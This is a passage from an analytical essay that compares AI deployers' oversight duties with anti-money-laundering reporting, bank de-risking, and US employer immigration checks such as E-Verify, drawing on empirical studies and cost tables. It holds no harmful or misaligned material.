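Data on individual banks give a more favourable picture. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which the authorities inspected 325. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at uninspected banks over the same period. For each inspected bank, they measured the change from the quarter before its first inspection to the quarter after. In their preferred analysis, they also weighted the uninspected banks to resemble the inspected ones in size, region, earlier reporting and other respects.

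The researchers measured a report's quality by the risk grade the bank gave it and by a separate rating from Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports. The unit rates each report from 0 to 5, based on an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as high. The table shows the estimated effects of an inspection on a bank's quarterly reports.

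| Outcome | Effect of an inspection |
|---|---|
| All reports | +3.6 (18%) |
| Reports that the unit rated high | +1.7 |
| Reports that the unit rated low | +1.6 |
| Share that the unit rated high | +3 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Reports that the bank itself graded high | +2.2 (17%) |
| Reports that the bank itself graded low | +0.5 (7%) |

The unit rated about half of the additional reports as high-risk, a share similar to that of the earlier reports. If banks had simply started to report on weaker evidence, most of the additional reports should have been weak. The estimated change in the high-rated share is imprecise (its p-value implies a range from about −2 to +9 percentage points), but it makes a large fall in quality unlikely. Banks' own grades improved more than the unit's ratings did. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed they were finding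 riskier transactions or wanted to give that impression.

The simple averages are less encouraging. In an average quarter before an inspection, the unit gave a high rating to 12 of a bank's 22 reports, or about 55%. Afterwards, it gave a high rating to 19 of 40, or about 47%. A few very large banks dominate these averages, so the weighted comparison is a better guide, but the drop is a reason to treat the question of quality as open.

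Follow-up action by the authorities increased reporting more than the inspection visit itself. The authorities took action in 192 cases, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. The researchers estimated that a visit alone added about one report a quarter, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and that follow-up action added about four more. They did not have enough data to separate letters from fines, so the study does not show that fines improve reporting.

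The study has other limits. The two authorities that inspected the banks did not choose them at random. The researchers work for those authorities, one of which also rated the reports. A high rating does not prove that anyone laundered money.

The results are also compatible with Takáts's model. Half of the banks operated in only one province, and these filed an average of 2.4 reports a quarter and usually none. Banks that report so little may not be looking for suspicious transactions, and in the model a higher expected penalty improves their reporting. A higher penalty does harm only above the upper limit, and many of these banks were probably well below it. Inspectors can also ask why a bank did not report a particular transaction and hear its explanation before proposing a penalty, so what the bank knew is somewhat easier to verify than the model assumes.

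Italian banks' reporting in an earlier period looks more like crying wolf. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined 2009 to 2012, after Italy replaced fixed reporting criteria with a risk-based approach. Banks now had to use their knowledge of each customer to judge what was suspicious, which lawmakers hoped would reduce useless reports. It concludes that banks instead began to report on weaker evidence. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, but 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010.

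The dismissal rate then fell to 4.0% in 2011. The researchers attribute this improvement to the unit's new computer system, not to better reports from banks. The backlog makes the figure hard to interpret. Unanalysed reports amounted to 37% of those the unit received from banks and other financial firms in 2011, up from 8% in 2008. If analysts started with the most promising reports, they would have dismissed fewer, whatever the quality of the rest.

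The paper's other evidence is weaker. Its measure of how much evidence banks required is based on the number of reports relative to crime in each province, so an increase in reports can lower it, whatever the cause. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues do not claim that their regressions show cause and effect. They infer from their theoretical model that banks missed less laundering, because they had no reliable measure of the cases that banks failed to report.

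The two Italian studies do not necessarily conflict. A vague new duty could have led banks to file many defensive reports in 2009, and by 2013 banks had more experience and inspectors were correcting those that reported too little. If AI deployers need a similar period to adjust, figures from their first year or two under Article 26 will be a poor guide to how the duty works later.

### Persuasion in the Netherlands and sanctions in the United States

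How regulators treat banks may matter as much as the size of the fines. *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the Netherlands and the United States after both had moved from fixed rules to a risk-based approach. According to Gara and colleagues' summary, Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks and the information in reports improved, while American supervisors preferred harsh sanctions and only the number of reports increased. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues add that over-reporting decreased in the Netherlands.

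Takáts's model would predict this, but a comparison of two countries cannot show that enforcement style made the difference, because they also differ in their banks, their courts and the crimes they face. The Italian inspections suggest that persuasion has limits too, since banks hardly changed after a visit with no consequences. The approaches are easy to combine. A letter telling a bank which transactions it should have reported is a sanction of sorts, and it also teaches the bank what to report. For AI, a regulator could similarly show an employer which wrong rankings its overseer had approved.

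### FinCEN's proposal to judge programmes by their results

American institutions now file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. FinCEN has been trying to shift attention from whether a bank has a programme to what the programme achieves. In 2020 it asked the public whether it should define an effective programme partly as one that gives the authorities information "with a high degree of usefulness". Many of the 111 comments supported the general aim, but commenters also complained that examiners' demands were unclear or inconsistent. Congress then passed a reform, effective from January 2021, that was meant to get investigators and regulators to give banks more routine feedback. Without such feedback, a bank can hardly learn which of its reports were useful.

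FinCEN first proposed new rules in 2024 and published another proposal on 10 April 2026. The 2026 proposal would "fundamentally reform" the programme requirements to make outcomes more effective for financial institutions, police and national security agencies, and would give FinCEN a larger role in supervision. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster, banks would focus resources on higher-risk customers and activities, and the Federal Reserve would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

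The comment period on the proposed programme rules ended on 9 June, and FinCEN had not announced a final version by early December. On 17 November, FinCEN also proposed changes to the rules on how banks check their customers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, welcomed those changes (FDIC, 2026).

To judge reporting programmes by their usefulness, we need to know how investigators use the reports. One use is to look for patterns across many reports. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of online investment scams that drew on 33,904 reports from September 2023 to December 2025 and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity. A report too weak to justify an investigation may still help here, and software can search weak reports with little effort, so over-reporting may do less harm than Takáts's model implies. But the $12.7 billion is only the amount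 that institutions found suspicious. It does not show how many cases the reports helped to solve, or how many of the reports investigators could have done without.

Tolerance for isolated failures would resemble Takáts's safe harbour, but regulators continue to impose large penalties. FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted wilful violations that included failing to file suspicious activity reports (*FinCEN Hits Bank of America With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over AML Failures*, 2026). Another regulator announced a $750 million penalty at the same time, which FinCEN credited against its own (MLex, *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*). In August FinCEN had fined a UBS brokerage $125 million, after the brokerage had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. Regulators can punish wilful failures and still forgive honest mistakes,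 but a compliance officer who cannot predict how an examiner will classify a missed case has good reason to file an extra report.

Morrison Foerster's summary of the proposals mentions no fee or penalty for needless reports. The new rules might therefore lower the expected cost of a missed case while needless reports still cost banks almost nothing. Even a well-chosen fee would not solve the whole problem, since a bank can avoid both the fee and the fine by closing the customer's account.

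## Banks that close accounts to avoid risk

A bank that has doubts about a customer can investigate, file a report, or end the relationship. In de-risking, a bank refuses a whole category of customers instead of assessing each one's risk. This form of defensive over-restriction is harmful because a business without an account can hardly pay its staff or receive money from abroad. Some landlords who must check immigration status similarly avoid whole groups of tenants.

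### Why a bank turns away honest customers

A money transmitter, a shop that sends migrants' earnings to their families abroad, handles a lot of cash and earns its bank very little. In this invented example, each shop brings the bank $3,000 a year before compliance costs. One shop in 100 launders money, and the authorities penalise the bank for one in 20 of the launderers it serves. If the penalty is $20 million, the expected penalty per shop is 0.01 × 0.05 × $20 million = $10,000. A proper check of a shop costs $5,000 a year and, for simplicity, always exposes a launderer. The table shows the bank's expected yearly profit or loss per shop, ignoring the small income it loses by turning launderers away.

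| Income per shop | Penalty | Keep without checking | Check | Close | Best choice for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $20 million | −$7,000 | −$2,000 | 0 | Close |
| $3,000 | $4 million | +$1,000 | −$2,000 | 0 | Keep without checking |
| $8,000 | $20 million | −$2,000 | +$3,000 | 0 | Check |
| $8,000 | $4 million | +$6,000 | +$3,000 | 0 | Keep without checking |

In the first row, the bank closes every account, although 99 shops in 100 are honest. With a lower penalty, it keeps every account and checks none. The bank checks a shop only if the check costs less than both the bank's income from that shop and the expected penalty, so no penalty will make it check shops that bring in $3,000. The moderate fines that Takáts recommended against over-reporting cannot solve this problem. The bank will check these shops only if checks become cheaper or the shops pay the bank more.

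*Debanked* (Whyte, 2024), a paper for a British free-market think tank, gives the example of an account that earns a bank £100 a year before the cost of risk. That cost is £150 for an average customer and £50 for a safe one. Checking whether the customer is safe would cost £100, which is more than the £50 profit from a safe customer, so the bank closes the account without checking.

Whyte wants the government to pay for the checks. Checking would then be the best choice in every row of the table. Whyte estimates that the additional checks would cost £170 million a year in Britain, but taxpayers would also pay the far larger sum that banks already spend on compliance.

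### Evidence that banks withdraw

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 406 banks about the years 2014 to 2016 for its report *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). The sample included all 115 banks operating near the Mexican border. An estimated 80% of these border banks (margin of error 11 points) limited or refused accounts for high-risk types of business because such customers drew heavier regulatory oversight. One bank said it had stopped serving money transmitters to look good to its regulator.

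GAO also estimated that almost 80% of border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. This is weaker evidence of de-risking because it includes banks that closed accounts on well-founded suspicion.

Banks near the border were less unusual than the headline figure implies, since an estimated 74% of banks elsewhere gave heavier oversight as a reason for limiting or refusing accounts. These percentages are shares of banks, not of customers. Two very large banks made most of the closures reported for 2016, and those closures came to less than half a percent of their accounts. The survey's response rate was 46.5%, and banks with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

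Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of suspicious activity reports, between one and four. Some bankers also admitted to defensive reporting, which means filing reports to avoid criticism from examiners on activity they did not think was suspicious. At a bank that does both, a report that takes an hour to prepare can lead to the closure of an innocent customer's account.

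British banks ended 45,091 customer relationships for reasons of financial crime in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the financial regulator's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (FCA, 2026). The count includes customers who had committed crimes such as benefits fraud, so the tenfold increase could partly reflect more crime or better detection. Whyte attributes about half of the 343,000 closures in 2021/22 to banks being unable to satisfy themselves that the customer was clean, and compares the closures with only 1,083 convictions for money laundering that year. But courts convict only some launderers, so the comparison does not show that nearly all the other customers were innocent.

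Banks also close other banks' accounts to avoid risk. A bank in Barbados that wants to pay a supplier in Texas usually needs a correspondent, a foreign bank that handles the payment for it. *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021) uses data from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, to show that the number of active correspondents worldwide fell by 22% between January 2011 and December 2019. BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) puts the fall at about 25% by 2020. Small states lost the most, with the average number of countries with which a jurisdiction had direct banking links falling by about 40% in Melanesia and 33% in the Caribbean.

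From 2011 to 2019, the number of payments rose by about 45% and their value by about 22%, even as the number of correspondent banks fell. The value of payments still fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions.

Much of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the bank that closed the accounts. Money transmitters serving Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia told GAO that they had lost accounts. Whyte cites a 2015 report that Somalis in the United States were paying agents to fly to Somalia with suitcases of cash. In a 2016 survey that Nance and colleagues describe, two-thirds of American non-profits working internationally had had problems with banks, though only 15% had them regularly. De Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*, add that excluded customers move to less regulated services and to cash, which increases the risk of laundering. The bank lowers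 its own risk, but the police know less because nobody is monitoring those payments.

### How far anti-money-laundering rules are to blame

Nance and colleagues accept that banks withdrew but find much evidence against the usual explanation, that rising fines frightened them away. They first note that the number of correspondents was already falling in 2011, before the large fines that critics blame, such as the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in December 2012. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces the retreat to the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which regulators made banks hold more capital and liquid assets, and correspondent banking became less attractive. So the fines did not start the decline. They may still have sped it up, but data that begin in 2011 cover too short a period to tell.

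Nance and colleagues also look at how different groups explain the decline in correspondent banking. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 95% of large international banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason, compared with 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. Authorities most often named low profitability (64%). The large banks made the decisions and should know why, but they also benefit if governments relax the rules. The local banks had less reason to protect the rules, but they could only guess at other banks' motives.

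The IMF calculated that penalties for failures to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing made up only 16% of banks' total misconduct costs. Many of the largest fines were for breaking sanctions. HSBC had understaffed its compliance department and failed to review transactions that its own systems had flagged, so its case should not frighten a bank that misses one suspicious payment. American regulators did, however, fine Citigroup $140 million in 2015 over weak controls at a small subsidiary, and Whyte says they had not discovered any laundering. But the largest fine Whyte lists, $9 billion for BNP Paribas in 2014, was for breaking sanctions, which supports the distinction Nance and colleagues draw.

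Most of the predicted damage did not appear. The average cost of sending $200 abroad fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017, though in Latin America and the Caribbean it rose from 5.9% to 6.2% between 2018 and 2019. Nance and colleagues acknowledge that costs might have fallen further without de-risking. They also note that non-profits reported delayed transfers to Europe more often than to the Middle East, which is not what one would expect if banks were acting on a fear of terrorist financing. But these figures are shares of complaints, so they depend partly on where non-profits send the most money.

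Critics of the regime have a good answer to the point about profitability. A bank that cites low profits may be describing an effect of the rules, because the cost of checking a customer and the expected penalty both make an account less profitable. Whyte's paper depends on this argument, though it is not a reply to Nance and colleagues. A senior US Treasury official made a similar point in a 2015 speech summarised by GAO, saying that banks closed accounts more because managing the risk had become too expensive than because they could not manage it. Capital rules also raise costs, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the regime.

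The two sides also rely on evidence about different customers. The evidence that anti-money-laundering rules caused closures is stronger for the border businesses, whose banks named regulatory oversight as a reason. It is weaker for correspondent banking, where the decline began early and other costs rose. The rules probably caused a good part of the border closures and a smaller part of the decline in correspondent banking, but no study gives the shares.

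Banks can also be stricter than the law requires for reasons that have little to do with large fines. De Koker and Casanovas draw on a 2011 study of South African banks, which declined to use the simpler identity checks the law allowed for basic accounts aimed at poor customers. Compliance officers said the rules were unclear, they expected stricter ones later, and their computer systems were expensive to change. Some banks found it easier to apply one strict procedure to everybody.

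### Twelve companies write to 5,000 banks

Under international standards, banks should follow a "risk-based approach" and scrutinize riskier customers more closely. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) tested whether they do. The researchers set up twelve real shell companies around the world. Shell companies have no substantive business and are often used to hide who owns money. The researchers then sent over 15,000 emails to about 5,000 internationally connected banks, asking to open a corporate account.

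The researchers randomly varied the risk and the reward that a company presented to a bank. Some companies came from countries associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, while others looked innocuous. To vary the reward, the researchers stated different revenues, which ran from $500,000 to $30 million in a 2021 draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism*. Because chance decided which approach each bank received, a difference in the replies could not be due to risky companies having picked laxer banks. The researchers recorded how often banks offered an account and whether they followed the rules on identifying the customer.

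In their published results, Findley and colleagues conclude that banks respond moderately to risk but not to reward, and that the effects are small. This does not fit the calculation in the table above well, because a bank that weighs income against penalties should be much more interested in a customer with sixty times the revenue. The results also don't look like wholesale refusal of risky customers. Behavioural economics, which allows for systematic departures from such calculation, fits some of the results but sometimes predicts larger effects than the study found.

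Findley and colleagues favour the explanation that banks follow organisational scripts. A script is an organisation's standard template for diagnosing a situation and responding to it. For instance, an employee might answer every company's enquiry with the same form and a request for the same two documents, whatever the company's country or revenue. Large organisations use scripts to manage complexity, but the risk-based approach expects the junior employees who handle applications to make fine individual judgements.

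The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The experiment recorded replies but did not observe any scripts. A bank that answers an email encouragingly can also still refuse the company later. The South African interviews provide more direct evidence, because compliance officers described the uniform procedures themselves.

De-risking may also be compatible with staff following scripts. Senior managers could weigh costs and penalties once, decide to stop serving money transmitters, and write that into the script. Junior staff would then turn away every transmitter and treat all other customers much alike. If so, a penalty changes behaviour almost only when managers revise the script.

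The overseer of a hiring tool will probably follow a script too, such as approving every ranking unless a field is blank. A larger fine would not make that person look more closely at an applicant with a foreign degree unless the employer rewrote the script. A regulator could learn a lot by reading the script, as well as by asking how many planted errors the overseer caught.

### Fixed costs and small banks

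Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a bank needs monitoring software and a compliance officer whether it has 5,000 customers or five million. A 2018 report by LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that anti-money-laundering work cost small American banks 0.83% of their assets and large ones 0.08%. The company has an interest in the subject because it sells compliance products, but the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar gap, with the relative cost about eight times higher for small banks.

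In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) studied the effects of tighter American enforcement from late 2012. Using data from 2010 to 2016, they compared other counties with those the White House had designated as centres of drug trafficking, where banks have more suspicious activity to deal with. Relative to elsewhere, small banks reduced their branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties, while large banks expanded there. The total number of branches in these counties did not fall relative to other counties. GAO had found that such counties were more likely to lose a branch in a given year, but new branches of large banks could have made up for these losses.

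Large banks made 14% more small-business loans under one federal programme in the affected counties. Relative to other counties, total lending there did not fall significantly, and the number of business establishments rose by about 1%. Ağca and colleagues suggest that large banks may have been better at some kinds of lending, especially loans with collateral or government support.

These results count against the fear that strict enforcement deprives whole areas of credit. Some customers may still have lost out, because a county's total lending can stay the same while its money transmitters lose their accounts. The comparison also cannot detect an effect that was equally strong everywhere. The researchers' data on compliance costs start in 2015, so they could not observe the rise in costs that their explanation requires.

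The number of suspicious activity reports rose disproportionately in the affected counties. Ağca and colleagues could not tell whether large banks had detected more laundering, filed more defensive reports, or taken on riskier customers.

Oversight of AI has fixed costs as well. Training someone to oversee a ranking tool costs about the same whether the employer fills 20 posts a year or 2,000, so large employers pay less per decision. The EU AI Act lowers the maximum fine for smaller firms but leaves most of this cost in place. In the table, when the penalty falls and the cost of checking stays the same, the bank keeps accounts unchecked instead of closing them. A small employer might likewise start using a tool it would otherwise avoid, with only a nominal overseer.

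### Rules against unfair closure

Governments have also begun to put pressure on banks not to close accounts. In Britain, a bank caused a scandal in 2023 by closing the politician Nigel Farage's accounts. The government responded, as Whyte recounts, by requiring banks to explain closures and give 90 days' notice instead of 60. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directing regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. They were also to identify and penalise banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank objected to their lawful business for political reasons.

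The order could remove reputational risk as a motive for closing accounts. About 68% of the border banks in GAO's survey that had closed accounts over money-laundering risk gave the reputational risk of the type of customer as a reason. But a bank that drops a money transmitter because checking it costs too much has no political motive, so the order's main prohibition does not cover this, the most common form of de-risking. Political closures appear to be rare, at least in Britain, where the FCA reported in 2024 that by far the most common reasons for refusing or closing accounts were inactivity and concerns about financial crime.

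A legal right to an account, which Whyte says exists in Belgium and France, goes further. If the bank in the first row of the table may not close the account, its best option is to check the shop, because it then loses $2,000 instead of $7,000. Combining a high penalty with a ban on closing accounts can therefore make banks check customers they would otherwise drop, although they will try to recover the loss from their other customers. With the lower penalty, the bank would still keep the account open without checking the shop.

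No comparable rule could sensibly force an employer to use a ranking tool. Such a rule is also less necessary, because a person can still read applications if the employer gives up the software, while a money transmitter that every bank refuses may have to close.

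## Employers and landlords who must check immigration status

A bank faces little penalty for filing a needless report or closing an honest customer's account. Since 1986, however, American employers have risked fines both for hiring people without permission to work and for turning away people who have permission but seem foreign. English landlords have been in a similar position since 2014, when the government began requiring them to check new tenants' immigration status, because they must also obey discrimination law.

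### A duty to inspect papers

The US Congress debated making employers check immigration status for 15 years before it passed the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986. Lawmakers wanted to remove the jobs that drew people across the border illegally. According to GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990), the Act requires employers to complete a form called the I-9 for every new employee, including citizens. At the time, workers could use any of 17 documents, ten of them issued by the immigration service, to prove that they were allowed to work. The employer had to examine the documents and certify that they appeared genuine and belonged to the worker.

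Employers have to notice an obvious fake, but they don't have to be experts in forgery. If a worker's papers looked genuine, the immigration service generally could not penalise the employer, even if the papers later proved false. This protection should prevent most defensive refusals. In the formula from the first section, M is the checker's loss from letting a wrong case through. M is close to zero for an employer who has seen convincing papers, so hiring the worker is the better choice if refusing would cause the employer any loss.

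The protection only helps employers who know about it and check the papers. A manager who never calls back applicants with an accent never has to check theirs. Congress foresaw this, so the Act also prohibited firms with four or more employees from discriminating by national origin or citizenship status. It required GAO to report three times on discrimination, and created a fast procedure for repealing the penalties if GAO found that they had caused widespread discrimination.

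GAO found this in its last report, but Congress kept the penalties. Later in 1990, Congress banned employers from demanding more or different documents than the law requires, and from rejecting documents that reasonably appear genuine. A 1996 amendment limited this ban to employers who intend to discriminate. For example, it is illegal for a café owner to accept a driving licence and a Social Security card from most new staff but also demand a green card from anyone with a Spanish surname, even if the owner thinks of this as being careful.

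### GAO's survey and its paired job applicants

In 1989 GAO sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 9,491 employers. A third of the sample was unusable, for example because the firm had closed or had no employees. Of the other 6,317 employers, 69% replied, and GAO weighted their answers to represent 4.6 million employers. The questionnaire listed hiring practices and asked which of them the employer had begun because of its understanding of the 1986 law. It never used the word "discrimination", and employers replied anonymously.

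| Practice begun because of the law | Estimated employers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not hiring people because of a foreign appearance or accent | 227,000 | 5% |
| Checking papers only for people who looked or sounded foreign | 346,000 | 8% |
| Either of these (national-origin discrimination) | 461,000 | 10% |
| Only citizenship discrimination, such as hiring only people born in the US | 430,000 | 9% |

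The 227,000 include an estimated 56,000 employers who refused people with Puerto Rican birth certificates, although Puerto Ricans are American citizens.

The best-known figure, 461,000 employers, combines practices that do different amounts of harm. An employer who checks only foreign-looking people may still hire them all. Selective checking can also make people lose jobs, for instance when a worker has left their papers at home and the job goes to an applicant who wasn't asked for any. GAO could not estimate how many people lost jobs this way. The 461,000 employers hired about 2.9 million people in 1988.

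GAO had no good measure of discrimination from before 1986, and no group of employers was exempt from the law, so it relied on employers' own accounts of their motives. Some may have exaggerated in the hope of getting the penalties repealed, and others may have hidden what they did. The rate at which minorities found work through state employment offices in three states showed no change after 1986, and neither did the number of discrimination charges filed with the main federal agency, but GAO considered both measures too insensitive to detect the effect. The survey is good evidence that the law caused some discrimination, but the 10% figure is rough.

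GAO and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, also tested employers directly. They recruited 16 male college students and formed eight pairs, each with one Hispanic student who looked and sounded foreign and one "Anglo" student who did not. They matched the students in each pair on education, experience and fluency. The pairs applied to 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego for entry-level jobs advertised in newspapers, and all the students said they were citizens.

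| Stage reached | Anglo testers | Hispanic testers | Anglo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an application | 342 | 327 | 5% |
| Received an interview | 229 | 172 | 33% |
| Received a job offer | 129 | 85 | 52% |

At one lunch company in the audit, the manager told the Hispanic tester that the job was filled. About two hours later the same manager interviewed the Anglo tester for three minutes and hired him. Overall, the Hispanic tester did worse with 31% of employers and the Anglo tester with 11%. The audit recorded what employers did, but nobody had run one before 1986, so it cannot show how much of the gap the law caused. The survey covered motives but did not observe behaviour.

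### Who checked, and who paid for errors

GAO concluded that the law had apparently slowed illegal immigration. An Urban Institute study estimated that border arrests from November 1986 to September 1988 were about 35% lower than they would have been without the law, and attributed most of the drop to the penalties on employers. Preliminary work by the RAND Corporation found a reduction of up to 20% in fiscal year 1987 that may have disappeared the next year. A University of Chicago team that surveyed Mexican towns found no reduction, and suggested that arrests had fallen because more migrants were paying professional smugglers. These findings are consistent with penalties that deterred illegal immigration at first and then became less effective, though it is possible that they never deterred it.

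Many employers did not check anyone. Of the employers who knew about the law and had hired someone in 1988, 65% said they had completed every form and 28% said they had completed none. The immigration service also looked for the forms that employers should have kept for 500 unauthorised workers it had arrested at work. It found no completed form for 278 of them.

By September 1989 the service had issued notices for about 36,000 violations of the paperwork rules and about 3,500 for knowingly employing unauthorised workers, with fines totalling about $17 million. The office that handled discrimination complaints under the Act had received 708 charges by the end of October. It had settled 83 of these, and only four employers had paid civil penalties. The law penalised both kinds of error, but employers were far more likely to pay for a missing form than for wrongly refusing a worker. Wrongful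 refusals are also harder to detect than missing forms or unauthorised workers because they usually leave nothing for an inspector to find, and GAO pointed out that rejected applicants often do not realise why they were rejected, or simply find another job.

### E-Verify and borrowed identities

In 1996 Congress authorised an electronic check to make forged papers less useful. The system, now called E-Verify, is voluntary for most employers under federal law, though some states and most federal contracts require it. According to a 2009 evaluation by the research firm Westat, the employer typed in details from the I-9, such as the worker's name, date of birth and Social Security number. The system compared them with Social Security records and, for non-citizens, with immigration records. If something did not match, the system issued a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer then had to tell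 the worker, who could contest the finding. A worker who did not contest it received a final nonconfirmation, and the employer was supposed to dismiss the worker.

A match shows that someone with those details exists and is allowed to work, but not that the new employee is that person. In 2008 the system could display a stored photograph for comparison only for green cards and work permits. An unauthorised worker who claimed to be a citizen and presented someone else's details would therefore avoid the photograph check.

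Westat estimated the results for cases submitted from April to June 2008:

| Share of all cases | Cleared at first | Not cleared at first |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised workers | 93.1% | 0.7% |
| Unauthorised workers | 3.3% | 2.9% |

About 54% of unauthorised workers passed the check, mainly because of identity fraud, while only 0.8% of authorised workers did not pass at first. Westat estimated these figures with a model because nobody knew each worker's true status. Its plausible range for the share of unauthorised workers who passed was 37% to 64%.

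A system with these error rates has a d′ of about 2.3 on the sensitivity index from the first section, slightly better than the hypothetical overseer who scrutinises a hiring tool well. This average is misleading because the system is good at catching made-up numbers but almost unable to catch a complete, genuine identity that belongs to somebody else. Testing an overseer of AI with planted errors could mislead in the same way, because the overseer could catch nine planted errors in ten and still miss every error of a kind that the testers did not think to plant.

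Accuracy for authorised workers later improved. According to the *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* by USCIS, the immigration agency that runs E-Verify, the share of workers whom the system first flagged and then cleared fell from 0.7% in 2005 to 0.3% in 2010. The summary describes a 2012 report by Westat. USCIS does not accept that these flags were errors, because the records did not match. But a newly married woman whose records do not match still has to sort them out to keep her job.

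Final rejections are more serious. USCIS reports that about 94% of those issued in fiscal year 2009 were correct, and gives an estimate of 176,000 out of 191,000. The remaining rejections, roughly 15,000, were of people who were entitled to work. Most of these could have been avoided, because some employers never told workers about the tentative finding or did not explain it clearly. Westat estimated that almost 99% of final rejections would have been correct if all employers had told workers about the finding and explained it clearly.

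The main human safeguard in the system was the worker's right to contest a mismatch. This depended on the employer telling the worker, and the employer lost little by not doing so. USCIS responded by adding an option to email workers directly. An AI deployer that has to tell people about a decision and their right to challenge it is in much the same position.

These evaluations are now old, and the system has grown since. In testimony to a congressional committee, Jenks said that employers used it to check 21.3 million new hires in the first half of fiscal year 2025, and that it confirmed 97.8% of them almost instantly. Jenks also acknowledged that people can still pass by using the identity of a citizen or an authorised worker. The confirmation rate counts these people as confirmed, so a high rate is not evidence that the old weakness has gone.

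### Mandates that many employers ignored

Alabama, Arizona, Mississippi and South Carolina each passed laws requiring employers to check every new hire with E-Verify. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such mandates, compared the number of checks with the number of hires and found that employers in these states checked only about 56% of new hires in the second quarter of 2017. The highest rate it found in any of the four states was 67%, in Arizona in 2015. Arizona's rate was about 34% in 2008, its first year under the mandate, according to figures Cato obtained through a records request. These rates are approximate because the number of hires is itself an estimate, but only a very large error could explain the gap between 56% and nearly full compliance.

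The share of Arizona's checks that identified a worker as unauthorised also fell, from a peak of 0.7% in the first year of the mandate to about 0.1% in 2014, and stayed there. National Review published an exchange about what this means. Perhaps unauthorised workers stopped applying to firms that check, which would be a success. They may instead have learned to use borrowed identities, or found work at the many firms that did not check. A low rejection rate cannot show which explanation is right, just as a low override rate cannot show why a human overseer rarely overrides an AI system.

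Federal contractors are now under similar scrutiny. Betz and Mizell (2026), in *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*, report that in November the government flagged 1,579 contractors over possible gaps in their use of E-Verify and set a deadline of 16 December. Agencies can compare records to find contractors that don't run the checks, but this won't reveal workers with borrowed identities, because their employer may have run every check.

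### Raids on firms that had used the system

On 10 June 2025, federal agents entered Glenn Valley Foods, a meat company in Omaha, Nebraska. *Take Back America Task Force Operation in South Omaha* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Nebraska, 2025) states that they found about 76 people working there unlawfully with Social Security numbers that belonged to others or that the government had never issued to them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, 2025) counted more than 100 victims of identity theft.

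The company had used E-Verify. According to the Flatwater Free Press, a local congressman said that the company had complied fully and was itself a victim. Fortune (2025) reported that federal officials also called it a victim, and that agents told its executives the system was "broken". The company's owner, Gary Rohwer, asked the government for a programme that would tell companies how to hire legitimate workers. The company had legal protection under the 1986 Act, but it still lost many of its staff in a day. M is therefore not zero for such an employer after all, and it will have a reason to avoid applicants who merely seem risky the next time it hires.

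E-Verify may also have worsened the harm to third parties. The Flatwater Free Press examined whether it pushes workers to use other people's identities instead of fake papers. It is plausible that some workers switched, because the check rejects invented Social Security numbers but not stolen ones. Victims of identity theft can then face tax demands on somebody else's wages. Nobody has measured how often workers switched because of E-Verify, and identity theft has many other causes.

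In January 2026, agents raided Zipps Sports Grill, a Phoenix restaurant chain that also used E-Verify. The government had compared wage records and, according to the IRS, found 76 employees whose identities were in use at three to 42 other employers in a single quarter. All had certified that they were citizens. Phoenix New Times reported that wages under one Social Security number totaled more than $180,000 across 17 jobs.

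In the Zipps Sports Grill case, unlike in the Omaha case, a manager gave new workers the documents of departed ones, according to the indictment. In June a court sentenced a kitchen manager at the chain to prison (KJZZ, *Zipps Sports Grill kitchen manager gets prison over undocumented workers*, 2026). E-Verify depends on the person running the check wanting an accurate answer, but an employer short of kitchen staff may prefer a quick confirmation.

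These raids show who could have caught the fraud, but not how often E-Verify fails, because agents choose firms they already suspect. An honest restaurant manager sees one plausible set of papers and one confirmation, and cannot see the 16 other jobs. The government can see them, but it asked employers to do the checking because they meet the workers. AI deployers are supposedly "best placed" to oversee AI for a similar reason, but a provider with hundreds of clients might notice a pattern of errors where each client sees only a single odd case.

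### The Right to Rent scheme

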